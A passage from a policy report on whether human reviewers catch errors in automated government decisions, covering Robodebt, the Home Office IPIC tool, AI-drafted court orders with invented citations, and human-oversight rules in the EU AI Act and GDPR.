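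Compensation took even longer. Claimants sued in 2015, and in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. Carr describes wage garnishments, lost homes and bankruptcies in the intervening years, harm that refunding the original sum did not repair.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar arithmetical error on a larger scale. From 2015, the government compared the annual income in people's tax records with the income they had reported every two weeks while receiving benefits. If someone did not supply payslips or other proof, the system averaged the annual income over the period of employment in the tax records and calculated a debt from the result. A student with irregular shifts could appear to have under-reported income in quiet weeks, even after reporting every payment correctly.

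As in Michigan, the person facing the debt had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips several years old. Many people paid because they could not disprove the debt or assumed the government's figures were right.

In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, decided that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not challenge the decision in court, but it kept using the method. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning about the ruling. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was invalid. In 2020, it announced refunds for about 470,000 debts, only a small fraction of which had reached the tribunal.

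The errors had lasted for more than four years, and it was mostly people outside the department who exposed them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had raised doubts about the legality of averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. Better detection of errors by the staff handling individual debts would not have been enough, because the method they had to use was itself faulty.

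People can't contest advice they don't know about. Eticas found that only 35% of the women it asked about VioGén knew their risk score. A woman who knows that the police consider her at low risk can point out a threat or a weapon they have overlooked. When women don't know their scores, the police lose this check from the people who may be best informed.

### When only an override needs a reason

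Fear of supervisors in Polish job centres can make it harder for officials to disagree with an algorithm than to agree with it. The design of software can have a similar effect. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for immigration enforcement action, including preparation for removal from the country. It applies fixed rules rather than machine learning. The campaign group Privacy International obtained partly redacted training materials for the tool through freedom of information requests.

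Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) describes these materials, which tell caseworkers to accept or reject each recommendation. Caseworkers must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. In the version for removals, a caseworker who rejects a recommendation chooses a reason from a menu and must also update other Home Office records. Caseworkers using this version have 20 days to change a rejection and 5 days to change an acceptance.

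Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that this design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations, especially when they have targets to meet and a backlog of cases. The Home Office replies that IPIC only makes recommendations and says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. It adds that staff must enter an accepted recommendation in another system before the action happens. In 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection and freedom of information in the UK, accepted that the tool only makes recommendations. The ICO was ruling on what the Home Office had to disclose and did not assess how carefully staff reviewed the recommendations.

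The documents support Privacy International's claim that accepting takes less effort. They do not show how much difference this makes, because they contain no acceptance rates and no sample of recommendations that experts have checked. Supervisors in Allegheny County also had to document their reasons for overriding a mandatory label, and they still overrode it for about a fifth of the children.

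If the extra effort affects officials at all, it should raise their signal detection criterion without changing their sensitivity. Raising the invented reviewer A's criterion from 0.5 to 1.0 would lower A's detection rate from 60% to about 40% and A's false-alarm rate from 10% to about 4%. For IPIC, the additional missed errors could mean that the Home Office wrongly selects more people for enforcement.

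It is useful to ask people why they rejected advice. According to the Home Office's training materials, the answers help identify problems in the rules or the data, and Michigan's list of reasons for reversal shows how informative such a record can be. But accepting advice leaves no comparable record, so a later auditor cannot tell whether the caseworker examined the file or just clicked a button.

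If officials had to give a written reason every time they accepted a recommendation, they might only write stock phrases. An agency could instead ask for the one fact in the file that best supports the decision, whether the official accepts or rejects the recommendation, or ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances and rejections. The agency could also use the sample to test how the paperwork affects decisions. It would compare how often officials override right and wrong recommendations when both choices need a reason and when only a rejection does.

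The Home Office already has some of the data for a first check. IPIC keeps each recommendation for at least five years, and managers can report on activity under each set of rules. The Home Office could match accepted recommendations with later appeals, complaints and cancelled removals, which would reveal some of the errors caseworkers missed. It would not reveal errors affecting people who never learned that the tool had selected them.

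## Court orders with invented citations

In Poland and Spain, nobody could say how much of the software's advice was wrong, because there was no set of correct answers to compare it with. When a language model helps write a court order, some of its mistakes are much easier to prove. If the order relies on a case that doesn't exist, anyone with a legal database can find that out in minutes.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Citations of US cases follow a fixed pattern of party names, volume and page numbers, a court and a year. A model learns this pattern from the many real citations in its training data, along with which names, courts and subjects tend to appear together. It can therefore write a plausible citation to a case that doesn't exist. Some AI tools first search for documents and give the model their text. That makes inventions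 less likely, but the model can still add details the documents don't contain.

In 2025, a federal judge in Mississippi cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. The judge's order attributed it to the Fourth Circuit. The citation is plausible because that federal appeals court covers Norfolk, Virginia, and decided a real school desegregation case, *Riddick v. School Board of the City of Norfolk*, in 1986.

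A judge who only reads an order with an invented citation has little chance of noticing it. Looking up the citation raises the judge's sensitivity, in the signal detection sense, from close to zero to close to perfect. When an invented case gets through, probably nobody looked it up. Examining a risk score more carefully may not help, since no record shows whether a defendant in jail would have returned to court if released.

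Only some of the errors in an order are this easy to check.

| Error | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Search for it in a legal database |
| The case is real but the quotation is invented | Search the text of the decision |
| The case is real but its outcome is misstated | Read the decision |
| A party, witness or event is not in the file | Compare the order with the court file |
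| The order misreads what a real case requires | Use legal judgment, on which experts may disagree |

### Judge Wingate's orders

In June 2025, a group of teachers, students and parents challenged a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. On 20 July, US District Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the state from enforcing parts of the law.

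*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes the errors the appeal court later listed. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. It attributed to the law four phrases that are not in it, including "critical race theory", and cited statements by four people who do not appear in the record. It also included the claim that the law had already led three institutions to cancel DEI programmes, which FindLaw reports was in neither the complaint nor the evidence.

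Lawyers on both sides noticed errors, according to Tallahatchie News. Two days after the order, the state consulted the plaintiffs and asked the court to correct it. Wingate replaced the order on 23 July with a version stamped 20 July but signed 22 July, as reported in ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. On 1 August he attributed the problems to clerical errors and refused to put the original back on the public docket.

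The corrected order still cited *Cousins*, although the news article *AI ruling?* (Vance and Bose, 2025) had reported on 28 July that Wingate's ruling referred to cases that did not appear to exist.

On 18 August, after a hearing with three witnesses, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction that would have blocked the same parts of the law until the case ended. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025) does not cite *Cousins*. But in it Wingate "generally incorporates by reference" the analysis in the restraining order, so the injunction relied partly on an order that did cite *Cousins*.

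The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In August 2026, the court's clerk told the lawyers to prepare to argue whether a different judge should take over the case, according to News From The States. On 22 October 2026, a three-judge panel vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it did not sanction Wingate.

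Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, quotes the opinion, in which Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". One colleague joined the opinion. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contains the result, so all three judges agreed to remove Wingate from the case but only two endorsed the criticism.

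### What is known about the use of AI

Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Wingate whether his chambers had used AI. Wingate (2025) replied in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" for the order of 20 July. He said the docketed document was an early draft that had skipped the usual review, including checks with citation software, and called this "a lapse in human oversight".

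This confirms that the clerk used AI on the first order, but not which errors came from the tool. Invented parties and quotations are typical of language models, so Perplexity is the most likely source, but the letter doesn't describe what the clerk asked or what the tool produced. The letter also doesn't mention *Cousins*. FindLaw found that citation in the original order, so it probably came from the same draft.

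Wingate's explanation also covers only the first order, and he does not say whether the corrected version went through the normal review. Either his chambers skipped the review twice in one week, or several people and a citation-checking tool missed a nonexistent case when they had good reason to be suspicious.

There is no direct evidence that anyone used AI on the August injunction. Its mistakes include dating a 2014 Fifth Circuit decision to 1998 and giving two different first pages for the same Supreme Court case. But both cases exist, and lawyers made similar mistakes long before language models.

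Smith wrote in the panel's opinion that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law. The remark is sarcastic, not a finding that software wrote the legal analysis. Law360's *'Grave Errors'* summarises the opinion as blaming the judge's careless use of AI tools. In the passage Arrington quotes, however, Smith blames Wingate for careless use of his judicial power. The panel also thought Wingate had misread real Supreme Court decisions, which a judge can do without using AI.

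It is also unclear whether the fabrications changed the result. At the appeal hearing, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. An experimenter would test this by giving comparable judges the same file without the false material. The appeal court could not do this, but sending the case to a new judge has some of the same effect, because that judge can decide without relying on the earlier orders.

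In the meantime, the state can enforce the law again. The plaintiffs lost the injunction partly because of errors they had not made and had helped to report, although they might have lost it anyway because of the panel's other objections.

### Two other routes into an order

Wingate withdrew his order on the same day that District Judge Julien Neals withdrew one in an unrelated securities case in New Jersey. Neals's opinion contained fake quotations and misstated how earlier cases had ended, as reported in ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*.

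Neals (2025) also explained the errors after a letter from Grassley. A law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone, although both the judge's chambers and the student's law school prohibited this. As in Mississippi, an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review. It stayed there from 30 June until the defence lawyers wrote to the court on 22 July.

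The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* states that both judges admitted their staff had used AI to draft the orders, but Neals admitted only to its use for research. This matters for prevention because a rule against AI drafting would not stop someone from copying a false quotation from a chatbot's research notes.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial judge refused to reopen a divorce in an order that cited two nonexistent cases. The Georgia Court of Appeals wrote in its June 2025 decision that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order. US judges often ask the winning side to draft an order, which the judges then sign.

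In her appeal, the wife pointed out the two false cases. The husband's lawyer did not address this and filed a brief with 11 more invented or irrelevant citations, including one supporting a request that the wife pay legal fees. The appeal court vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected that the lawyer had used generative AI but did not establish this.

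| Order | Who let the error through | Who caught it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingate, false parties and quotations | Law clerk and judge | Lawyers on both sides | Within 2 days |
| Wingate, *Cousins* | Law clerk and judge, in two versions | Reporters, and later the appeal court | About a week for the reporters, 15 months for the appeal court's ruling |
| Neals, false quotations and outcomes | Intern and judge's chambers | Defence lawyers | 22 days |
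| *Shahid*, two false cases | Husband's lawyer and trial judge | Wife, then the appeal court | On appeal |

In each of these cases, someone other than the court that issued the order found the error first, usually an opponent or other outsider with a reason to read the order closely.

### When each checker relies on the others

Many people can work on a court order. A clerk may assume that the judge will read the draft carefully, while the judge assumes that the clerk has looked up the cases. A judge who signs a lawyer's draft may expect the other side to object to anything false. Each assumption is reasonable, but together they can mean that nobody checks the cited cases.

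Suppose that anyone who looks up a false citation has a 90% chance of noticing that it is false.

| Arrangement | False citations that get through |
|---|---|
| One person looks up every citation | 10% |
| Three people each look up every citation, independently | 0.1% |
| Three people each look up a random fifth of the citations, because they count on the others | 55% |

In the third arrangement, three people each check a little and catch only 18% of false citations. Each misses 82%, so 55% (0.82³) get past all three, far more than get past one person who has to check everything.

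Adding a second person may not help. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in simulated flights. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automated aid had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. Flying differs from reading draft orders, but the result is a reason not to count each extra signature as an extra check.

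None of the three court cases proves that people relied on each other in this way. Wingate and Neals both say that drafts skipped the review, which is a different failure. The two failures can be hard to tell apart afterwards, because a reviewer who signed without checking leaves much the same record as one who never received the draft.

Prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed documents with AI-related errors in four criminal cases within two months, after using AI to write or proofread them. Johnson (2026), in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, reports a sworn statement by Madison Maxwell, a former prosecutor who handled three of the cases. Maxwell says that a supervisor encouraged the use of AI without any policy or training, that junior lawyers had little supervision, and that the supervisor would not let her report the errors immediately.

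Maxwell was arguing against a sanction, so she had an interest in spreading the blame, and a judge is now investigating. Even so, her statement raises the possibility that staff who use AI to proofread add errors at the stage that should remove them. She also says she still can't be certain which mistakes were her own, so an office that doesn't keep its drafts may be unable to find out where its checks failed.

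The opposing side can't always be relied on to catch errors either. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* reports that in another Mississippi case, both sides filed documents with AI-created errors, and the judge removed all four lawyers. Default cases like those in Los Angeles usually have no opponent to read the order.

### What incident collections can show

Several people collect cases like these. The best known is probably the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, whose public database had hundreds of entries by the end of 2025. It covers decisions in which a court discussed false material that AI produced or may have produced. Most entries concern filings by lawyers or people representing themselves.

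Such a collection is good evidence of what can go wrong. It can show that false quotations from real cases recur alongside invented cases, so checking that a case exists isn't enough. It can also show how errors came to light and what courts did about them.

It cannot show how often AI-assisted orders contain false citations. That rate would be:

Error rate = AI-assisted orders with a false citation ÷ all AI-assisted orders

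The collection can't give an error rate. It includes only errors that someone noticed and a court discussed, so it undercounts them by an unknown amount. The number of orders prepared with AI is also unknown, because judges seldom disclose whether their staff used it. A growing collection could mean that errors are becoming more common, that more people are using AI, or that opponents have learned to look for errors.

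The same problem affects comparisons within a collection. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who submitted false material had most often used chatbots. This could be because chatbots invent more than specialised legal tools do, or because far more people use chatbots. Opponents may also seem best at detecting errors partly because the errors they miss seldom enter the collection.

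Courts could measure the rate of false citations directly by drawing a random sample of their orders and having someone look up every citation. This would take less work than agencies need to measure most other errors. If a check of 300 orders found no invented case, the true share of orders containing one would probably be below about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The checkers would not need to know who had used AI, and they could also cover default cases, where no opponent is likely to complain.

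### Immunity and verification rules

A person harmed by such an order usually can't sue the judge for damages. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, decided in August 2026, a man sued a Nevada state judge for allegedly "relying wholly" on AI to decide his case. He argued that judicial immunity did not cover a ruling made without human thought because it was not a judicial act. Federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the lawsuit because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and the dispute concerned a case before the state judge. Law professor Eugene Volokh posted an excerpt from the decision at Reason.

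Navarro did not find that the state judge had used AI. Under the decision, the man could not bring this kind of lawsuit even if the allegation were true. He could still appeal or make a disciplinary complaint, but immunity removes one incentive for judges to check citations.

Lawyers face more direct consequences, such as fines or removal from a case. Federal rules already required them to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before filing a document. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify that they had checked any AI-generated text, but dropped the proposal in 2024.

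On 31 July 2025, about a week after the two withdrawals, the Administrative Office of the US Courts sent judges interim guidance on the courts' own use of AI. According to a passage quoted by Neals, the guidance is meant to allow "use of and experimentation with AI tools" while protecting the courts' integrity. The office's director, Robert Conrad, told Grassley that it also recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces. Under a rule in force since September 2025, California courts that allow generative AI must adopt policies requiring staff to take reasonable steps to verify its output. Judges deciding cases are exempt from the rule and have a separate, non-binding standard.

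Both federal judges also changed their procedures. Neals had previously told staff orally about his ban on generative AI, and he then put it in writing. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review each draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must print every cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it.

The printing rule is the most promising of these measures because nobody can print a case that does not exist. Unlike a signature, a printout is also evidence that someone looked for the case. The August injunction cites 26 cases, so at two minutes each, finding them all would take less than an hour. But a printout helps with a false quotation or a misstated outcome only if someone reads it, and the rule would not have caught the invented plaintiffs and witnesses. To catch those, the clerk would also have to attach the relevant pages of the court file.

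There is little evidence that any of these rules work. The intern in New Jersey broke two bans, and staff in both judges' chambers did not follow the review procedures already in place. These cases don't show how many errors the rules have prevented, because collections leave out errors caught before publication. Chambers could record those errors privately. A court could also test the printing rule by introducing it in some chambers before others, then auditing a random sample of orders from each to see whether the rule reduces errors in issued orders.

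## Laws that require human oversight

The verification rules that courts adopted after the invented citations work only if staff look up each case. Broader laws on automated decisions also depend on how people behave. When a legislature lets an agency use a risk score on condition that an official reviews it, it assumes that the official can notice a wrong score and will act on it. Researchers can test that assumption with the same measures they have used on caseworkers, call screeners and judges.

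### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for public benefits, policing and courts. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, usually the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

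- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely or over-rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual because statutes rarely name a psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), who examine the legal effect of naming it, describe the provider's duty as enabling awareness of the bias. An official who can define automation bias may still approve a recommendation without opening the file, and so miss any errors in it. If an on-screen warning satisfies this part of the article, a provider could comply without helping officials detect more errors.

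The rule that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively" seems to require more, but the article sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Technical standards could set one, but they are late, which is one reason the EU has postponed these rules.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are important because two-person crews in the simulated flights missed as many problems as people working alone. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate.

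Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the agency using a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. These duties address problems that a provider can't fix, such as the Polish clerks' lack of time and fear of their supervisors. But the article lets agencies organise their own resources and doesn't specify how long a reviewer should have for each file.

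These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, set new dates for both articles.

| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| New systems in listed areas, such as benefits, policing and courts | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems that are part of certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
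| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

A benefits office that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply. The same regulation weakened a duty already in force on staff's understanding of AI, or "AI literacy". Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support it, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

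### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, with safeguards such as the right to ask for a person to intervene.

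Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies does not depend on how the software works. The AI Act's preamble, however, excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The income averaging behind Robodebt and many of Michigan's false fraud findings was simple arithmetic, so the AI Act might not cover a similar system in Europe, but the GDPR could.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency could try to avoid it by having an official click "approve" on every case. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected one version of the argument that a person had made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself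 be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company might have to answer for the decision under Article 22, because the lender could say that a person had made it and SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision.

The case concerned private companies, but its reasoning could extend to a public agency that uses another body's score. The score's legal status would then depend on how people act after receiving it.

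The German court that referred the case had observed that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. This is strong evidence that banks' decisions agreed with the scores, but it doesn't show how much the scores influenced them. Suppose staff refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The score changed about 5 decisions if staff would have refused 90 of those applicants without seeing it, and about 65 if they would have refused only 30. Finding out which is true would require withholding the score in some cases, as the Dane County trial did.

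The EDPS suggests a more cautious rule: when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an agency should presume that the system is operating autonomously and apply effective oversight. It offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

### "Meaningful" involvement

The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act also relaxed the restrictions on solely automated decisions. Organisations may now make most of them if they provide safeguards, including a way to contest the result, though stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive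 data such as health records.

The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but the ICO had already used the word in its guidance. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, quotes the ICO's 2020 guidance, under which a decision does not escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". Reviewers need the authority to depart from the algorithm's advice and must weigh it along with everything else they know about the case.

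Green also reports that guidance from the ICO and European data protection authorities treats very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that its decisions are solely automated. Frequent agreement is a reasonable trigger for an investigation but a poor test of compliance, because a good reviewer would seldom override a very accurate system.

The European Data Protection Supervisor considers oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions. That is a much better starting point for a test, but someone still has to define quality, including how to weigh missed errors against false alarms.

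### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for meaningful human involvement. His argument against them has five steps:

1. Governments allow algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees each one.
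2. This protects people only if the person can correct the algorithm's errors and take account of what it leaves out.
3. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore gives little protection.
5. Because it appears to give protection, it makes flawed algorithms easier to adopt, and it moves the blame from the leaders who chose them to the staff who use them.

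Most of the evidence is about the third step. Green cites experiments in which people followed inaccurate advice and rejected accurate advice. In other experiments he cites, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

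He also notes that agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green relies on examples for the fifth step. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a risk score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in that case its use needs a better safeguard than an assurance that it won't change them.

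Detroit police officers arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the officers could have been more careful, but that the people who bought and sold the system are more responsible.

### Evidence from two experiments

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the hiring and lending professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. This supports Green's third step, but carelessness is not the only reason for the result, because a recommendation to hire a man instead of a woman can look reasonable in any single case. The discrimination is visible only across many cases, in a pattern that an individual reviewer may never see but an agency could look for in its records.

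The researchers also held interviews and workshops with participants. According to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the findings suggested a need for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Policy Lab recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

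Public officials don't have a company's profits to protect, and many have explicit duties of equal treatment, so they might resist a discriminatory system more often than company employees. But they can also put their employer's interests first, for example when a manager wants to clear a backlog, and they would find it just as hard to see a pattern from single cases.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested 292 people online. Participants made predictions and chose whether to use a recommendation from an algorithm or from another person. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time, and being able to adjust its recommendations raised that share by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. Sele and Chugunova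 conclude that putting a human in the loop made decisions less accurate.

People were more willing to use the algorithm when they had the chance to oversee it, but the results were no better. This is some of the more direct evidence for Green's fifth step, though it comes from individuals choosing a source of advice rather than from a legislature or an agency buying software.

The finding about accuracy is weaker evidence about officials, because online participants have no case file, interview or professional training to help them check the recommendation. An official with good independent evidence could do better.

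### Replies to Green

Some reviewers do correct mistakes. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the tool's errors, though some staff may simply have ignored the tool. The law students in Los Angeles caught most of their assistant's errors. Both groups had information that could expose an error, such as the county's records or the original court documents. The third step of the argument is therefore too general. Whether people can oversee a system depends on what they know, how much time they have and what kind of errors the system makes.

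This reply weakens Green's conclusion less than it might seem to. He calls the limits of improved human oversight an open empirical question and includes cognitive forcing among the promising designs. He argues that agencies should have to show that oversight works before they rely on it. A few successes in other offices would not meet that burden.

Another objection is that many experiments Green cites score people on how accurately they predict outcomes, although call screeners and judges can have good reasons to override an accurate prediction. Green accepts that algorithms leave out relevant considerations, but replies that people who see a risk score tend to give risk too much weight.

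Oversight may also have value beyond detecting errors. A person can listen to a claimant, explain a decision and take responsibility for it. Contact with the claimant can also bring out new facts, as it did in some of Michigan's reversed cases. Green objects that a right to human intervention after the decision relies on the person harmed to ask for it. Michigan's experience supports his objection, since few of the people falsely accused appealed.

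### Institutional oversight and public registers

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it and a public or elected body to approve the justification. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions.

The agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable no matter how accurate the system is. Green gives police facial recognition as an example. The agency would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake.

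| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test how they perform together. Green suggests testing lay people in a laboratory first, then practitioners, and continuing to monitor the system in use. For the approval stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on each technology, and the council discusses it at a public meeting.

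Institutional oversight also relies on assumptions about how people will behave, which Green does not test. Council members may approve an impressive report as readily as officials approve an impressive recommendation. The process also depends on the report containing useful figures, and public registers of algorithms show that publication alone doesn't ensure this.

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues studied the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The register covers Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on applicants' eligibility. In it, the city insists that Avola makes no automatic decisions and that the caseworker has the final say. The city also records that it has assessed data protection and fundamental rights, but does not give the results.

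The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, which included a question about which error metrics the city used to evaluate Avola. The answer was that errors do happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without that number, nobody can tell how many errors caseworkers should catch, and therefore whether giving them the final say protects anyone.

De Troya and colleagues also held workshops and interviews with eight people from the city, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society groups. One participant, a legal adviser, noted that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. For example, they might be short of time or have to justify to quality assurance staff each departure from Avola's advice. Another participant said Avola might use out-of-date personal data. If the caseworker trusted the program because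 it "implements the law", the city could wrongly refuse a benefit.

These are possible rather than recorded failures. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment, and they did not observe caseworkers or measure Avola's accuracy. Their study shows a lack of evidence that oversight works, but it does not show that oversight fails.

Other Dutch authorities describe the same software in similar terms. The Algorithm Register's *Assess assistance application*, an entry from the Leiden region, states that an employee makes the final decision. The Algorithm Register's *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, in its automatic English translation, states that Rotterdam checks the calculation rules systematically and that "no errors are accepted". It also states that Avola can give wrong advice only if it receives wrong information. That overlooks mistakes in turning a law into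 software, like those that made Robodebt unlawful. Rotterdam acknowledges that bad advice could lead an employee to refuse a benefit, but the entry doesn't report how often Avola is wrong or how often employees override it.

### What would show compliance

An agency can easily document that it has trained its staff, put a warning on the screen and recorded an official's name on every decision, even if nobody in the office catches an error. The legal requirements can instead be restated as claims that the agency could check.

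| Requirement | What should be true in practice | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can detect malfunctions (AI Act) | They override wrong advice more often than right advice | Detection and false-alarm rates on files that experts have decided independently |
| Reviewers remain aware of automation bias (AI Act) | They look for contrary evidence even when the advice seems plausible | Records of which documents they open, with and without advice |
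| Reviewers have the authority and support to override (AI Act) | Disagreeing does not cost them much more than agreeing | Time and paperwork for each choice, override rates on busy days, and supervisors' reactions |
| The decision is not solely automated (GDPR and UK law) | Reviewers consider the case and sometimes reach a different result because of it | Decisions on comparable files with the advice shown and withheld |

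No court or regulator has adopted this table as a legal test, and an agency could satisfy some rows while failing others. For example, a reviewer might open every document and still misunderstand the rules. Withholding the advice would show only how much it influences decisions, and strong influence may be welcome if the advice is good.

An agency that tests reviewers with 20 pieces of wrong advice can be 95% confident that their true detection rate is above half only if they catch at least 15. A test soon after launch could also overstate that rate. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports research in which people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors, and recommends testing users after repeated exposure.

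To detect discrimination, the agency would need to compare outcomes between groups across many decisions, since reviewers who see one case at a time can't be expected to find the pattern. That comparison requires records, and the AI Act requires agencies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, with a minimum of six months. Michigan's review covered fraud findings up to almost four years old, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months would have little chance of reconstructing what its reviewers saw.

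## What carries over from the laboratory and what does not

An agency that wants evidence that its reviewers catch errors will probably borrow a laboratory method, but experimenters can arrange conditions that an office often can't. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says most empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and argues that research and practice have become disconnected. Six assumptions behind laboratory methods matter most for public decisions, and the cases in this report met them unevenly.

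| Laboratory assumption | Cases that met it | Cases that did not |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer is known | Food-assistance questions, debt files, existence of a cited case | Dutch vignettes, child-welfare screening, bail |
| The reviewer first decides without advice | Allegheny County, in part | Nearly all the others |
| Feedback comes promptly | None consistently | Michigan, Robodebt, bail |
| The reviewer gains or loses by the result | Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany | Food-assistance caseworkers, most salaried officials |
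| One person decides alone | Food-assistance and debt trials | Allegheny County, court orders |
| Accuracy is the only aim | Food-assistance questions | Bail, child welfare, Michigan's fraud findings |

### Facts, rules and discretion

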